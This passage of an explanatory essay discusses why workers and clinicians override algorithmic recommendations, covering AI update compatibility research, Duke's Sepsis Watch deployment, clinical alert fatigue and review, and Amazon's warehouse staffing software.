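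These figures mean that workers switched to a larger box for 57 fewer of every 1,000 targeted packages but still did so for 238. The new version may also waste cardboard. Under the original instructions, workers did not switch to a larger box for 705 of the 1,000, so if the new version simply prescribed a larger box for every targeted package, those 705 would get bigger boxes than they needed.

The fall in packing time matters more than the fall in switching, because a company can get perfect compliance by telling its workers to do whatever they already do, including their mistakes. A bail algorithm trained to predict judges' overrides might learn to recommend detaining people with out-of-state addresses, because the weaker judges gave those addresses too much weight. Those judges would like its recommendations more, but the recommendations would be worse.

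### A better version with new mistakes

Changing a system can also invalidate what its users have learned about it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who works for a year with a 95% accurate system and learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate version that makes mistakes on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps relying on the system for those patients, even when it is wrong.

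An example with the weights used earlier, 10 for an undetected error and 1 for a check, shows how much damage this can do. An old version of the system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, all among the 200 on dialysis. The nurse has learned this, so she checks those 200 and follows the system for everyone else. The developer could replace the old version with either of two others that each make only 50 errors.

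| Version | Where the errors fall | Cost if she keeps checking dialysis patients | Cost once she knows where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 of the 200 dialysis patients | 200 | 200 |
| Update A | 50 of those same 100 patients | 200 | 200 |
| Update B | 50 of the 100 patients over 80 who are not on dialysis | 700 | 100 |

Update B halves the errors but more than triples the cost, because the nurse is checking the wrong patients. Once she knows about the over-80s, Update B becomes the best of the three. A clear note sent with the update could therefore save 600.

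Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits its predecessor with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

The old version was right about 900 patients. Update A is also right about all of them, so it scores 1. Update B is wrong about 50 of them, so it scores 850/900, or about 0.94, which does not look alarming.

The score counts every new error equally. If Update B's 50 errors had instead affected dialysis patients whom the old version got right, it would also have scored 0.94, but the nurse would have caught every error and the cost would have stayed at 200. A second definition in the paper accounts for this by requiring the new version to be right in every case where the old one was right and a particular user trusted it. To apply this definition, the developer has to know what each user trusts, which is difficult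 with thousands of users.

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test the effect of updating an AI system. Players had to decide whether to accept the system's judgement of whether an object was defective. If they accepted, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, so accepting every judgement also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did worse after an update that introduced new errors than they would have done with no update, while an update without new errors improved their results.

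In the game, errors followed a simple rule that players could discover. When a real system starts to fail in different cases, the change does less harm to users who had never worked out where it fails.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors when they train a new version. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which grows as predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues minimise L + λD instead, where D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right. If λ is 1, a new error counts twice as heavily as an equally bad error on a case the old version also got wrong. A larger λ makes the update more compatible but eventually less accurate. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

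Without this penalty, models for predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital had compatibility scores between 0.40 and 0.76. Their training data grew from 200 examples to 5,000, probably a bigger change than in most updates. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored the training to individual users and improved the tradeoff between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

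### Sepsis Watch

When an accurate alert reaches the wrong person, as some did at the Mayo Clinic, the work around it needs to change. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had tried alerts for deteriorating patients, but they had tired the staff without improving outcomes. In 2016 the hospital brought together doctors, nurses, data scientists and technical managers to design both a sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, and the procedure for using it. The hospital launched the system in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team made its decisions.

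Clinicians chose the measurements, thresholds and time windows that would define sepsis. The team started in the emergency department because 68% of the hospital's sepsis cases appeared within 24 hours of a patient's arrival there. Where the system is used also affects the share of its alarms that are correct. About 6.5% of adults who came to the department had sepsis, so an alarm with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right 38% of the time there, compared with 16% on the ward in the earlier example.

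The team decided to send the alerts to nurses on the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than to bedside staff, who were already tired of alerts. One of these nurses reviews the patients on a tablet or phone and calls the emergency doctor about each one at high risk. No patient goes on the treatment list until the doctor in charge has reviewed the case and agreed. The first version of the software let users hide a patient for 12 hours. After repeated meetings with the nurses, the designers removed this option so that every patient stayed visible.

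Clinical leaders also valued a high share of correct alarms over a model they could interpret. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but is treated in largely the same way, so an explanation would seldom change what a doctor did.

Consulting with clinicians may not have prevented every problem. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes Sepsis Watch as estimating a patient's chance of meeting the sepsis criteria within four hours. The team deliberately gave the model information about antibiotics and blood tests that doctors had already ordered, because this made it more accurate. The model may therefore have the same label leakage as Epic's first model.

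There is little evidence about patients' outcomes. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, attributes better compliance with treatment guidelines to Sepsis Watch, but the figures it gives are from before the launch. It also describes the system as still under evaluation. A validation at another health system, Summa Health, covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, but it tested only whether the model could detect sepsis and did not measure whether patients did better.

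There is more direct evidence for a different sepsis model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* compared two emergency departments before and after they adopted it. Compliance with treatment guidelines rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Other changes at the same time could have contributed. But nurses reported passing the concern on to a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner, so the alert probably had some effect.

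None of this shows how much a hospital gains from designing a system with its users, because no one compared the same model with and without their involvement. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reviewed studies of such projects and found that the studies' designs and outcomes varied too much to combine their results.

### Who reads the complaints

Even a carefully designed alert can break after its launch, and users' comments help only if someone reads them. At the Mayo Clinic, according to Al Wahsh and colleagues, whoever proposes a new alert has to report on its value within three months of launch. The committee that approves alerts has since added dashboards to monitor them for longer. A dashboard can show that overrides doubled but not why, so the committee still needs to ask people who know the work.

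Three months is a reasonable time to judge whether an alert is useful, but too long to leave a fault uncorrected. The broken digoxin rule in Boston produced about 500 unnecessary alerts a week. If the hospital group had waited for a three-month review to fix the rule, doctors would have seen about 6,500 unnecessary alerts. A complaint that an alert contradicts the patient's chart should go straight to someone who can check the rule and switch it off.

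It is harder to decide whether to withdraw a working alert that people dislike. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that primary care doctors overrode 60% of the alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease and put off another 15% until the next visit. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart and would not close without a response. "Never met him yet. This field is too early," one doctor wrote. In four cases doctors apparently ordered a drug by mistake.

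The alert was worth keeping, although a committee that saw only this record might well withdraw it. It was part of a randomised trial in which the same alerts ran silently for a second group of doctors. Doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendation 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for those who did not, and their patients' blood pressure fell further. Many doctors had apparently read the alert, closed it and acted later. Showing it at a better moment would be preferable, but the designers had found no other moment that suited every doctor's routine.

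Hospitals can use the same method before they withdraw an alert, by running it silently for a random half of their doctors. If those doctors' patients receive care no worse than other patients do, the hospital can remove the alert, unless a regulator requires it.

Without such a test, they can at least count interruptions. Staff at the Mayo Clinic acted on the alert about suicidal thoughts once for every 52 times it appeared. If acting on it once is worth more than 52 interruptions, and many people would say it is, the hospital should keep the alert and improve it. The true number of interruptions per useful action is higher, because staff would have taken some of these actions without the alert.

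### Redesign, training or automation

A manager could object that changing a system whenever employees ignore it rewards stubbornness. Employees who are wrong would get their way, and those who merely find the system a nuisance would learn to ignore it more. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who kept postponing orders that an algorithm recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. The study attributes this behaviour to bias. An algorithm redesigned to suit these managers would automatically order stock at the wrong time.

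The objection is right about companies that treat every override as evidence against the system, but it doesn't apply to a company that uses overrides only to decide what to investigate and keeps a change only when results improve. The Alibaba researchers could defend their redesign by pointing to shorter packing times, even if every worker who switched boxes had been lazy.

Adjustable forecasts are easier to criticize, because they give people control mainly to get them to accept the model. In the first round of their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to forecasting methods. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged were about as accurate as those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and more accurate than those who could adjust them freely. So a company that can require employees to use the model's forecasts may gain no accuracy by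 allowing adjustments, though its employees will probably be happier. Adjustments are more useful where people are free to reject the model.

Automating the decision makes sense when the user knows nothing relevant that the system doesn't, the system has done well in tests on that decision, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Reordering a familiar brand of soap probably meets these conditions, but ordering a new product may not. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved on a model's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. The retailer could automate orders for its established products and leave the rest to managers.

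Automating a decision also removes a human check on it. If Allegheny County had let its risk score decide which families to investigate, nobody would have made up for the false zeros.

Training is the better answer when the system is sound and its users are mistaken about it. A hospital can find out whether the system is sound by checking its data, target and timing before questioning the nurses' beliefs. A nurse who greatly underestimates how many alarms are right needs to see the ward's results. A radiologist who counts the same shadow twice needs to know what the AI system has already taken into account. But more training is unlikely to help doctors who open a tool less often as their shift goes on, as those using SHAKED did.

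A current dispute at Amazon involves the same choice. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), summarising a Business Insider report, says that managers have repeatedly overridden or disabled software that recommends where to move workers. They complain that it misses what is happening on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. Internal documents reportedly say that recommendations alone won't change the managers' behaviour and describe a plan for the software to enforce them. Amazon rejects this account and says it is testing the tools at a few sites to inform managers, not to replace their judgement.

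BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers resisted particularly when a recommendation threatened to leave their own area short of staff. A manager whose superiors judge her by her own area's output has a reason to keep her workers, even if she believes the building as a whole would do better if they moved. Judging her by the whole building's output might change that, but training or a more accurate model would not. If the software does overreact to brief slowdowns, enforcing its recommendations would spread the mistake to every area. Amazon could find out by enforcing them on randomly chosen shifts and comparing how many parcels leave the building on those shifts and on the others.
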